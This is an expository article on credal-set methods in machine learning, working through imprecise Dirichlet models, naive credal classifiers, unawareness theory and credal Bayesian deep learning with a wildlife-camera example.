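# Credal-set methods in machine learning and the uncertainty that comes from unawareness

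## Sets of probabilities, hypothesis spaces and unawareness

Credal-set methods are machine-learning techniques in which a model predicts with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The idea comes from philosophy and statistics, where such sets describe the beliefs of someone whose evidence is too thin to justify exact probabilities. Machine-learning researchers treat the spread of the set as a measure of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

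A wildlife camera's classifier, the program that labels its photographs, might be trained on pictures of foxes, badgers and deer. For each new photograph it returns three probabilities, one per animal, which must sum to one. If a raccoon walks past, the output might be 0.7 for badger, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for deer. No choice of the three numbers can represent "something else". A set of such triples can express more doubt than a single triple, but it is not obvious that this is the kind of doubt needed for the raccoon.

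### What the classifier can choose from

The *outcome space* is the list of outcomes over which a model's probabilities must sum to one, which here are fox, badger and deer. The *hypothesis space* is the set of input-to-prediction functions from which a learning method can choose. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, write it as $\mathcal{H} = \{h : \mathcal{X} \to \Delta_K\}$. Each hypothesis $h$ takes an input from $\mathcal{X}$, such as a photograph, and returns a point in $\Delta_K$, the set of all probability distributions over $K$ classes. A neural network's hypotheses are the functions its architecture can compute with different weights, and training picks one of them. A bigger network offers more functions to choose from, but they all assign probabilities to the same three labels because the definition of $\mathcal{H}$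 fixes $K$.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is due to randomness in the process and remains even when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to the learner's lack of knowledge, and further information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The possible answers are the same and a person may be equally unsure of both, but looking in a dictionary settles the second.

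Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a prediction. The first is aleatoric. A certain kind of blur in a photograph taken at dusk might be a fox six times in ten and a badger the other four, and someone who knew those frequencies perfectly would still have to guess. The other two are epistemic. The best function in the hypothesis space may miss the true frequencies, which they call model uncertainty, and the function found by training may fall short of the best one, which they call approximation uncertainty. Most methods deal only with approximation uncertainty and assume the hypothesis space is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think this is mostly safe for neural networks, because such a flexible space will contain something close to the truth, provided one takes for granted the other assumptions of the set-up, which include a fixed list of outcomes.

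Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. If a camera gains an infrared channel, two animals that looked alike may become separable, so more data can remove uncertainty that was previously aleatoric. Researchers also disagree about whether the error from an ill-fitting hypothesis space is aleatoric. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that says it is, since no amount of data removes the error within that class of models, and another that says it is not, since a better class would remove it.

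The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible by more data" has a worse problem, which Young (2026) shows with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Every training example is at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit, about which the training examples carry no information. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty at input 1, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label, stays at $\log 2$ however many training examples are added, but a single observation at input 1 reduces it to zero. So the information that would reduce epistemic uncertainty need not be more of the same data.

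The raccoon is a harder case than Young's because nothing in the camera's model represents a raccoon. In Young's construction, the model includes both values of the hidden bit from the start, and the learner is only collecting data in the wrong place.

### Two coins with one prediction

Let $\alpha$ be a coin's chance of landing heads. Someone who knows that the coin is fair puts all their belief on $\alpha = 1/2$. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages over $\alpha$, weighting each value by the belief in it, and for the unknown coin this gives

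$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The fair coin gives 1/2 as well. The two people know very different amounts, but no one can tell them apart from their predictions alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example, and they credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with the underlying complaint that knowing two chances to be equal is a different state of knowledge from not knowing the chances.

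Sets of probabilities distinguish the two cases. A set containing only the distribution that gives 1/2 to each side represents the fair coin, while the set of all distributions over heads and tails represents the unknown coin. A run of tosses might then narrow the range for the unknown coin's chance of heads from [0, 1] to [0.4, 0.6].

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes, which takes the place of a single distribution. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Closed means that the set includes its own edge, so that smallest and largest values exist. These values are the *lower probability* and the *upper probability* of an event $A$:

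$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} p(A),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the credal set. Either one fixes the other, because $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$.

Suppose that for one photograph the camera's set contains the distributions (fox 0.6, badger 0.3, deer 0.1) and (fox 0.2, badger 0.7, deer 0.1) and every mixture of the two. Fox then has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6. For badger these are 0.3 and 0.7, and for deer both are 0.1. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) follows the usual interpretation, in which the randomness within each distribution is aleatoric uncertainty and the extent of the set is epistemic uncertainty.

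A Bayesian can reply that averaging over $\alpha$ hides the difference between the two coins. Their full distributions over $\alpha$ look quite different, since one is flat and the other is a spike. Each is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probability distributions, which is the main alternative to a credal set. The Bayesian can add that the difference is irrelevant to someone who has to bet right now. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede this, but answer that systems can often decline to predict or gather more data, in which case it matters which kind of uncertainty they face.

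They also doubt that a flat distribution expresses ignorance, because its flatness depends on how one describes the unknown. If a cube's edge is between 1 and 2 centimetres, a flat distribution over the edge gives probability 0.5 to edges below 1.5 centimetres, and so to volumes below 3.375 cubic centimetres. A flat distribution over the volume, which is between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, gives those same volumes a probability of about 0.34. Yet someone who is ignorant of the edge is just as ignorant of the volume. The set of all distributions over the possible cubes is the same under either description. Statisticians have developed "non-informative" priors partly to meet this difficulty, so the argument counts against the flat prior more than against second-order distributions in general.

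### From Levi and Walley to machine learning

The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), he insisted on distinguishing someone who has an exact degree of belief but cannot report it exactly from someone whose belief would stay indeterminate even under perfect introspection. He thought the second was the interesting case. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* made the same distinction and gave statisticians a worked-out theory. The encyclopedia suggests thinking of a credal set as a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

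Much of the motivation for using sets of probabilities came from an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set with red at exactly 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3 fits both. Its lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so a person who compares bets by their lower probabilities would make both choices. A competing explanation is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

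Machine learning took up the idea around 2002 with Zaffalon's credal classifiers. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes them as extending Bayesian classifiers to sets of posterior probabilities, which makes them more robust when samples are small. Sets appealed to later researchers for much the same reason as in the coin example. A set expresses ignorance as what *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) roughly calls a plain absence of knowledge, whereas a single distribution adds assumptions beyond which hypotheses are plausible. Löhr and colleagues add a practical reason to use sets. In fields such as medicine, catastrophic errors tend to involve classes with small probabilities, for which single estimates are least reliable.

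Their paper also shows how to build a set of probabilities from a hypothesis space. The method scores each hypothesis by its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the training labels divided by the probability the best-fitting hypothesis gives them. It keeps every hypothesis that scores at least $\alpha$, a threshold between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the coin's $\alpha$). The lower and upper probabilities of each class are the smallest and largest that the remaining hypotheses give it. At $\alpha = 1$ only the best fit remains, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the set grows to include every distribution over the $K$ classes.

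Relative likelihood compares hypotheses only with one another, so the best one always scores 1, even when they all fit badly. The score therefore cannot show that the whole set of hypotheses is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman noted this problem in an earlier method with the same normalisation.

### Unlisted is not the same as improbable

A person is *unaware* of a possibility when it never comes to mind, which differs from considering it and giving it a low or zero probability. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, contrasts this with two older notions from economics, risk and ambiguity, in which the person knows all the possibilities. Under risk, the person also knows their probabilities, while under ambiguity, the person struggles to assign them.

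Three rangers go through the camera's photographs. The first cannot tell whether a shape is a fox or a badger. The second has thought about wolves and gives them probability zero because none have lived in the region for centuries. The third has never thought of raccoons. The second and third rangers are easy to confuse because neither assigns positive probability to the animal in question. But the second is certain that no wolf will appear and would bet heavily on it, while the third has no belief about raccoons at all, not even that none will appear.

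Economists have turned that asymmetry into a test. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) characterises a person as unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are null, meaning that the person's choices ignore what a bet would pay in either case. For the second ranger, only the wolf is null. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) has a matching axiom that someone is aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its negation. The test needs care in practice, because offering the third ranger a bet on raccoons makes the ranger aware of them. Schipper's example is an investor who buys a firm without noticing some liabilities in the small print.

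In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson adopt a broad definition of awareness. An agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. It makes no difference whether the obstacle is a missing concept or a moment's inattention. The definition applies naturally to a classifier, even though a classifier has no mind and its designers may know what a raccoon is. The camera's classifier cannot factor in raccoons, so by this standard it counts as unaware of them.

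Whether the usual mathematics can describe such a state at all is a matter of dispute. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, start from a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows that he does not know. In their model $\Omega$ is the set of all states of the world, $K(E)$ is the set of states in which a person knows that event $E$ holds, $U(E)$ is the set of states in which the person is unaware of $E$, and $\neg$ means "not". They ask for four things:

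- Plausibility: someone unaware of $E$ does not know $E$, and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU introspection: nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event, so $KU(E) = \emptyset$.
- AU reflection: someone unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of $E$.
- Necessitation: everyone always knows that some state in $\Omega$ holds, so $K(\Omega) = \Omega$.

Schipper (2014) gives the proof in one line:

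$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K \neg K(U(E)) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset.$$

The first step is AU reflection. The second applies plausibility to the event of being unaware. By KU introspection, nobody knows of their own unawareness in any state, so "I do not know that I am unaware" is true in every state and is therefore $\Omega$. By necessitation, everyone knows $\Omega$, so nobody is unaware of anything in any state.

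The theorem depends on all four conditions. Holliday rejects plausibility as stated and shows that slightly weakening a key axiom is enough to avoid the conclusion. Fritz and Lederman, in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), deny that the theorem rules out standard state spaces. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that such spaces may fail for one but work well for the other two.

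Necessitation is the key condition for credal sets. Schipper points out that both probabilistic and ambiguous beliefs satisfy it. In the camera example, every member of a credal set gives "fox, badger or deer" a probability of one, so the lower probability of that event is also one, even for the widest possible set. The question is still open, however, because a formal model derives sets of priors from unawareness itself.

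### Missing distinctions and missing outcomes

Steele and Stefánsson use the term *awareness growth* for coming to consider a possibility or distinction that was previously absent. They illustrate two forms of it with a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting or to buy, and who at first considers only whether the rent will go up. In *expansion*, the tenant becomes aware of an outcome that lay outside all the old ones, such as the landlord selling the flat. In *refinement*, the tenant draws a new distinction within existing outcomes. For example, after hearing that interest rates might rise, the tenant splits each existing possibility into a version with higher rates and a version without. The two forms can also happen together.

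For the camera, splitting "deer" into roe deer and fallow deer is refinement. The old probability of deer still makes sense and only has to be divided between the two species. Adding "raccoon" is expansion, which is a more serious problem because the earlier predictions gave a total probability of 1 to fox, badger and deer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention the same problem with their coin. A learner can estimate the coin's bias from a series of tosses, but a new rule could make "invalid" a third possible result. They add that classes also appear and disappear over time in real classification problems. Some methods include a catch-all outcome such as "other" to allow for new outcomes.

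Given these two forms, it is useful to ask how the members of any credal set differ and what they all share. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a recent method that forms the set from the predictions of several neural networks trained from different random starting weights. Its members come from different starting weights but share the same labels. Löhr and colleagues' method judges candidate distributions by the training photographs that resemble the new one. A photograph of a raccoon that resembles none of them would produce a very wide set, in the limit every distribution over fox, badger and deer, but none of these distributions would include raccoon as a label.

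## Credal classifiers built from sets of priors

The first credal classifiers grew out of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the unknown quantities chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*. Most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same prediction after thousands of photographs, but after only ten they may not, and then the prediction partly reflects an arbitrary choice of prior. The credal alternative, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it, is to start with a set of priors and apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. Each posterior gives one prediction for the next photograph, so the result is a set of predictions.

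### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Suppose the wildlife camera has recorded 7 foxes, 3 badgers and no deer, and ignore for now what the photographs look like. The unknown quantities are the chances of the three animals. The usual prior for such chances is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a second-order distribution that one can think of as a batch of imagined photographs. The number $s$ is the size of the batch, and $t_k$ is the share of it that shows animal $k$. If $n_k$ of the $N$ real photographs show animal $k$, the probability that the next one does is

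$$\frac{n_k + s\,t_k}{N + s}.$$

A single prior fixes the shares. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, introduced, fixes only $s$ and lets the shares take any positive values that sum to one. The probability of an animal with count $n$ is lowest when almost none of the imagined photographs show it and highest when almost all of them do, which gives the interval

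$$\left[\frac{n}{N+s},\ \frac{n+s}{N+s}\right].$$

With $s = 2$, the probability of a fox is between 7/12 and 9/12, that of a badger between 3/12 and 5/12, and that of a deer between 0 and 2/12. The upper values cannot all hold at once. If both imagined photographs are foxes, the probabilities are 9/12 for a fox, 3/12 for a badger and 0 for a deer.

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists four single priors that statisticians have proposed for expressing ignorance. On these ten photographs, the four priors give probabilities of 0, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08 for a deer, all of which lie inside the interval.

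The width of the interval is $s/(N+s)$ for every animal. It is 1 before any data and 1/2 after $s$ photographs, so $s$ is the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision. As $s$ approaches 0, a single photograph of a fox makes it practically certain that the next animal will be a fox. As $s$ grows without limit, the interval stays at [0, 1] whatever the camera records. Bernard gives 1 or 2 as the suggested values and says the choice is not settled. One argument for $s = 1$ is that it makes the interval for the next observation match the limits from a frequentist method.

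Because $s$ must be chosen, the model does not start from complete ignorance. A set containing every possible prior would never learn anything, which is why Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, use the term "near-ignorance". Every prior in the set has the same $s$, so data update them all at the same rate.

For the unknown coin of the previous section, a single symmetric prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before any tosses and after 100 heads and 100 tails. Over the same tosses, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ narrows its interval for the probability of heads from [0, 1] to about [0.495, 0.505].

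The interval for fox also stays the same if someone splits deer into roe deer and fallow deer. Under a uniform prior over the chances, one of Bernard's four priors, that split lowers the probability of a fox from 8/13 to 8/14, even though there are no new photographs. Walley wanted to avoid this. His motivating problem is to predict the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag of unknown contents, where "we do not know what outcomes are possible". He concluded that inferences should not depend on how the outcomes are divided.

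### From counts to a classifier

A classifier also has to use what is in the photograph. The *naive Bayes* classifier describes each case by a few features, such as the weather and the animal's size, and assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. For a class $c$ and feature values $a_1, \dots, a_k$ this gives

$$P(c \mid a_1, \dots, a_k) \propto P(c) \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(a_j \mid c).$$

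The assumption is often false, since large animals may shelter from rain more than small ones do, but it reduces learning to counting. Zaffalon's naive credal classifier keeps this assumption but replaces the single prior with a set of priors.

1. Count how many training cases belong to each class, and how often each feature value occurs within each class.
2. Replace each estimated probability with a *local credal set*. There is one for the class probabilities and one for each feature within each class. In Corani and Zaffalon's version, the imagined cases supply all of them, so that
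$$P(c) = \frac{n(c) + s\,t(c)}{N+s}, \qquad P(a_j \mid c) = \frac{n(a_j, c) + s\,t(a_j, c)}{n(c) + s\,t(c)},$$
where $n$ stands for counts, $t$ for shares of the imagined cases, and the shares $t(a_j, c)$ add up to $t(c)$ for each feature.
3. Multiply the probabilities as in naive Bayes. Each choice of shares gives one posterior distribution over the classes.
4. Compare the classes in pairs. Class $c'$ *dominates* class $c''$ if it is more probable under every posterior. To check this, the method finds the prior that is least favourable to $c'$ and tests whether the ratio of the two probabilities still exceeds 1.
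5. Return every class that no other class dominates.

With one feature, the class counts cancel and the test is easy to do by hand. Suppose 4 of the 7 foxes appeared in dry weather and 3 in rain, while 1 badger appeared in dry weather and 2 in rain. The smallest possible ratio of fox to badger is the fox count for the given weather divided by the sum of the badger count for that weather and $s$. For a new photograph in dry weather with $s = 2$, this ratio is 4/(1 + 2), which is more than 1, so fox dominates badger. Fox also dominates deer, because 4/(0 + 2) is more than 1, so the output is "fox".

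In rain, the ratio of fox to badger can fall to 3/(2 + 2), so fox no longer dominates badger. Badger does not dominate fox either, because the ratio of badger to fox can fall to 2/(3 + 2). Deer is still ruled out, because the ratio of fox to deer is at least 3/(0 + 2). The classifier therefore outputs "fox or badger". Fox is more probable, by 3 to 2, if the imagined photographs contain no animals in rain, but badger is more probable, by 4 to 3, if both show badgers in rain. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, call such a case *prior-dependent*, because its most probable class changes with the prior.

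The naive credal classifier can return slightly more classes than those that are most probable under some prior in its set. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, compare two rules. *Maximality*, which the naive credal classifier uses, keeps every class unless a single rival is more probable under every distribution in the set. *E-admissibility* keeps only classes that are most probable under at least one distribution. In their example with four distributions, one answer is never the most probable, but it is more probable than each rival under at least one of the four, so maximality keeps it. E-admissibility never returns more classes than maximality, but it is typically harder to compute.

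The dominance test also works poorly when a class never appeared in training with one of the new photograph's feature values. If the photograph shows snow and no training fox appeared in snow, for example, some priors make a fox in snow almost impossible. The worst ratio for fox is then zero, so fox cannot dominate any class, however strongly the other features favour it.

*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) points out that one can reinterpret the 2008 classifier as a set of naive Bayes classifiers, one per prior. These classifiers differ in their imagined cases but share the real counts, the features, the independence assumption and the list of classes.

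### The 2008 experiments

Corani and Zaffalon tested their classifier on 18 data sets from a public repository. They trained on half of each data set and tested on the other half, deleted 5% of the feature values at random, repeated the deletion 100 times and set $s = 1$. They compared it with ordinary naive Bayes using a standard prior. In the version where only the choice of prior could cause indecision, the averages over the data sets were:

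| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases where the credal classifier returned one class | 91.1% |
| Its accuracy on those cases | 83.2% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on the remaining cases | 48.4% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on all cases | 80.5% |

When the credal classifier returned several classes, the true class was among them 84.0% of the time. In these cases, excluding data sets with only two classes, it returned an average of 2.6 classes out of an average of 8.8. It was least decisive on a data set of glass samples, which had seven classes and only about 100 training cases.

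In every data set, naive Bayes was less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier withheld a single answer. Any sensible rule for setting aside hard cases would produce some drop, and the probability that naive Bayes outputs could serve as such a rule. Corani and Zaffalon therefore compared cases in which naive Bayes was equally confident. It gave its chosen class a probability above 90% in 62% of all cases. The credal classifier withheld a single answer on 1.5% of these, and naive Bayes was right on 54% of that group, against 94% of the rest. This is better evidence for the method than the overall averages, because no cut-off on the naive Bayes probability would have separated the two groups as well as the credal classifier did.

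On a data set of spam emails, the credal classifier also gave a single answer for about 40% of the cases in which naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability of only 50–55%. A probability near one half can come from plentiful evidence that is balanced, in which case changing the prior has little effect on it.

The classifier can also allow for ignorance about why values are missing by considering every way of filling them in, rather than assuming they are missing at random. Corani and Zaffalon tested this on congressional voting records, using members' votes to predict their party. They hid certain votes by one party's members in the training data and by the other party's members in the test data. Naive Bayes scored 88.2% in cross-validation, which estimates accuracy by repeatedly holding out part of the training data, but only 71.4% on the test data. The cautious classifier named a single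 party in 55.3% of the test cases and was right in 99.2% of those. In the remaining cases, naive Bayes was right only 37.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

This caution makes predictions needlessly vague when the missing values are harmless. With 5% of values deleted at random across the 18 data sets, the same setting gave a single class only 33.0% of the time, and otherwise returned 6.0 classes on average. A classifier that always returned every class would never be wrong, so the accuracy of sets means little without some penalty for their size. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derived a score for set-valued predictions that depends partly on how averse the user is to variable results.

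### Other things to make imprecise

Later methods applied credal sets to other parts of the model. Corani and Antonucci started from AODE, a method that weakens the naive independence assumption. AODE averages one classifier per feature, and in each classifier all the other features may depend on that feature as well as on the class. A Bayesian version weights the classifiers by how well they predict the training labels and by the prior probability that each is the true model. Corani and Antonucci replaced this single prior with a set of priors, requiring only that every classifier get a probability of at least 0.01. With ten features, the prior probability of any one classifier therefore ranges from 0.01 to 0.91. Without that minimum, the training data would not narrow the range of weights.

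The members of this set differ in how they relate the features to one another, unlike the members of the naive credal classifier's set. They are still limited to a short list of structures written in advance. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of these structures is correct, which Corani and Antonucci say is generally untrue. Because Bayesian averaging also tends to put nearly all the weight on one classifier, they developed a second version with smoother weights. Both credal versions returned small, highly accurate sets of classes on prior-dependent cases, and the smoother version compared favourably with earlier credal classifiers.

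A Bayesian network is a graph showing which variables depend directly on which others, together with a conditional distribution for each variable. A credal network usually keeps the graph fixed and replaces each conditional distribution with a credal set. Sum-product networks build a complicated distribution from layers of weighted sums and products, and credal sum-product networks, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention as a more recent extension, make the weights imprecise. Credal decision trees make the class proportions at the nodes imprecise, typically through Walley's interval, and credal forests combine many such trees. All these methods take the list of classes as given.

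### More photographs and unlisted animals

The interval's width, $s/(N+s)$, shrinks quickly as the number of photographs $N$ grows. With $s = 2$, it is about 0.17 after 10 photographs, 0.02 after 100 and 0.002 after 1,000. If the 1,000 photographs show 700 foxes and 300 badgers, the probability of a fox is between about 0.699 and 0.701. Only additional photographs narrow the interval, so the ignorance it measures comes from having too few observations to estimate the frequencies of known categories.

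In the naive credal classifier, the width of the intervals also varies from case to case, since the training data may contain many foxes in rain but few in snow. More data narrows these intervals too, even when the independence assumption is wrong. All the members of the set then converge on the same naive Bayes classifier, and their agreement is not evidence that the classifier is good. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms, the set captures approximation uncertainty but misses model uncertainty.

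However, a large sample does not settle every question about frequencies. Bernard gives an example that applies to 100 photographs that show no deer. With $s = 1$, the probability that the next photograph shows a deer is at most 1/101, but the probability that a deer's chance of appearing exceeds one in a thousand can be anything from 0 to about 0.905. This interval is wide, as it should be, because 100 photographs are too few to detect an animal that rare.

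After the original ten photographs, the deer has an interval from 0 to 2/12 because it is on the list but none of the photographs shows one. The raccoon has no interval because it is not on the list, and more photographs labelled with the three listed animals cannot give it one. An analyst could add the category "other", as Bernard allows. The formula would then give "other" the same interval as deer, and this edit alone would lower the lower probability of "fox, badger or deer" from 1 to 10/12, with no change in the photographs.

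In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin (2005) object that deer and "any animal not yet seen" should not get the same interval, since the second includes deer and other animals too. They also object that the interval for an unseen animal does not depend on how many kinds the camera has already recorded. Ten pictures of ten different species give more reason to expect a new species in the next picture than ten pictures of foxes do.

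Their alternative represents each species as a single unbroken segment of a wheel, with the number and order of the segments unknown. Ten observations mark ten lines that cut the wheel into equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to land in any slice. With 7 foxes and 3 badgers, six slices have fox lines on both sides, two have badger lines on both sides, and two have a fox line on one side and a badger line on the other. An unseen species could occupy part or all of these last two slices. Deer can take up only one of them, because its segment is unbroken, so its interval is 0 to 1/10. Unseen species together can take up both, so the interval for any unseen animal is 0 to 2/10. If the ten photographs had shown ten different species, none of them deer, the interval for deer would still be 0 to 1/10, but the interval for any unseen animal would be 0 to 1.

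The wheel has drawbacks too. Its results depend on how finely one records the categories, which is the dependence Walley set out to remove, and it gives a species seen only once a lower probability of zero. It also assumes that whoever records an observation can tell for certain whether it belongs to a new category. A ranger looking at the photographs might be able to, but the camera's classifier has only three labels, so it would record the raccoon as a fox, a badger or a deer, and the count of species would not change.

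## Credal Bayesian deep learning

The sets of priors in the previous section describe how often each animal appears. Credal Bayesian deep learning also uses sets of priors, but they describe the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes.

A *Bayesian neural network* has a fixed *architecture*, meaning the number, size and wiring of its layers. Ordinary training picks one setting $\theta$ of the weights, while a Bayesian network keeps a distribution over all settings. Bayes' rule turns a prior $p(\theta)$ into a posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ by means of the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$, the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to the training labels $D$. The prediction for a new photograph $x$ averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

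$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

In practice, a program draws a number of settings from the posterior and averages their predictions.

Nobody has a considered opinion about the value of one weight among millions, so researchers choose the prior largely by convention. This choice still affects the posterior, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) says researchers have examined it too little.

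### From priors to a region of outputs

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, replace the single prior and the single likelihood with sets of each. A journal version followed in 2024. The method has six steps:

1. Choose $K$ priors over the weights. One suggestion is to use normal distributions centred on negative, zero or positive values, each with a variance of 3 or 7, which makes six priors.
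2. Choose $S$ likelihoods. For a classifier, each likelihood comes from a different architecture.
3. Compute an approximate posterior for each of the $K \times S$ pairs.
4. For a new input, average over each posterior separately. This gives $K \times S$ predictive distributions, and the predictive set consists of these and all their mixtures.
5. Compute the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of the predictive set.
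6. Return a small set of outputs to which every member gives a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an error level that the user chooses.

A *finitely generated credal set* consists of finitely many distributions and all their mixtures. Its *extreme members* are those that are not mixtures of other members. The probability of an event under a mixture always lies between its lowest and highest probabilities under the components, so the extreme members alone determine the lower and upper probabilities. Caprio and colleagues say that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough.

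The camera's set from the first section contains (fox 0.6, badger 0.3, deer 0.1), (fox 0.2, badger 0.7, deer 0.1) and their mixtures. With $\alpha = 0.1$, step 6 returns "fox or badger", because every member gives that pair a probability of 0.9 and none gives any single animal that much. For each extreme member, the method finds the smallest region with a probability of at least 0.9, then takes the union of these regions. The union can be larger than necessary, and Caprio and colleagues describe a tighter region that would take much more computation. A user who needs a single label can take the one with the highest lower probability, here badger at 0.3.

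### Why finitely many priors are enough

The set of priors contains every mixture of the $K$ chosen ones, so it is infinite, yet the method computes posteriors only for the chosen ones. To see why this works, take two priors $p_1$ and $p_2$ and mix them with weight $\beta$. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the probabilities that the two priors give to the training labels, so that $m_i = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p_i(\theta)\, d\theta$. Bayes' rule then gives

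$$\frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,[\beta p_1(\theta) + (1-\beta) p_2(\theta)]}{\beta m_1 + (1-\beta) m_2} = w\, p_1(\theta \mid D) + (1-w)\, p_2(\theta \mid D), \qquad w = \frac{\beta m_1}{\beta m_1 + (1-\beta) m_2}.$$

The posterior under the mixed prior is a mixture of the two posteriors with a new weight $w$. If the first prior gives the training labels four times the probability that the second does, an equal mixture of priors becomes a mixture of posteriors with weights 0.8 and 0.2. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so does $w$, so the mixed priors produce exactly the mixtures of the two posteriors. Predictions are averages over the posterior, so they mix in the same way.

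The derivation also shows that the data never remove a prior from the set. Even if $m_1$ were a million times $m_2$, the second posterior would still be an extreme member, because the set includes the case $\beta = 0$. Bayesian model averaging, which puts a single distribution on the prior-likelihood pairs, would give that posterior almost no weight.

The argument applies only to mixtures, and many reasonable priors are not mixtures of the chosen ones. For example, a normal prior with variance 5 is not a mixture of normal priors with variances 3 and 7. The set is infinite, but it omits most of the priors that would ordinarily be said to lie between its members.

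### Mixed likelihoods and approximate posteriors

Whether the same argument works for likelihoods depends on how they are mixed. It works if they are mixed per data set, which means that a single likelihood is correct for all the training labels but nobody knows which. The likelihood of the whole data set is then $\gamma L_1(D \mid \theta) + (1-\gamma) L_2(D \mid \theta)$, and the derivation is the same.

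The other option is to mix them per observation, so that each label has its own chance of coming from either likelihood. The likelihood of $n$ labels is then a product of $n$ sums:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\gamma\, \ell_1(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) + (1-\gamma)\, \ell_2(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\right].$$

Multiplying this out gives $2^n$ terms, one for each way of assigning the labels to the two likelihoods. The method computes posteriors for only the two terms that assign every label to the same likelihood.

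The difference can be large. Suppose weight settings A and B have equal prior probability, and there are two training photographs of foxes. Under the first likelihood, A gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 for the first photograph and 0.1 for the second, while B gives 0.3 for both. The second likelihood swaps A's two numbers. Under either likelihood, the pair of labels has a probability of 0.09 for both settings, so A has a probability of 0.5 in both posteriors and in any mixture of them. Mixing the two likelihoods equally for each photograph instead gives the pair of labels a probability of 0.25 under A and 0.09 under B, which raises the posterior probability of A to about 0.74.

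Caprio and colleagues define a likelihood as a distribution over the outputs for one input, which suggests mixing likelihoods separately for each observation. They also state that if the true prior and the true likelihood belong to their sets, the true posterior belongs to the posterior set. The example shows that this guarantee can fail for the set the method computes. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) presents a related method that avoids the problem by mixing the likelihoods of whole data sets. The paper also states the assumption behind such a set, that the true data-generating process lies inside it.

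A second difficulty is that exact posteriors can be computed only for the simplest networks. The method therefore uses *variational inference*, which replaces each posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, usually normal distributions that treat the weights as independent. The exact posterior under a mixture of two priors may have two peaks, and the normal distribution closest to it is generally not a mixture of the two normal distributions the method computed for those priors. The approximate set can therefore exclude the true posterior even if the true prior and likelihood belong to their sets.

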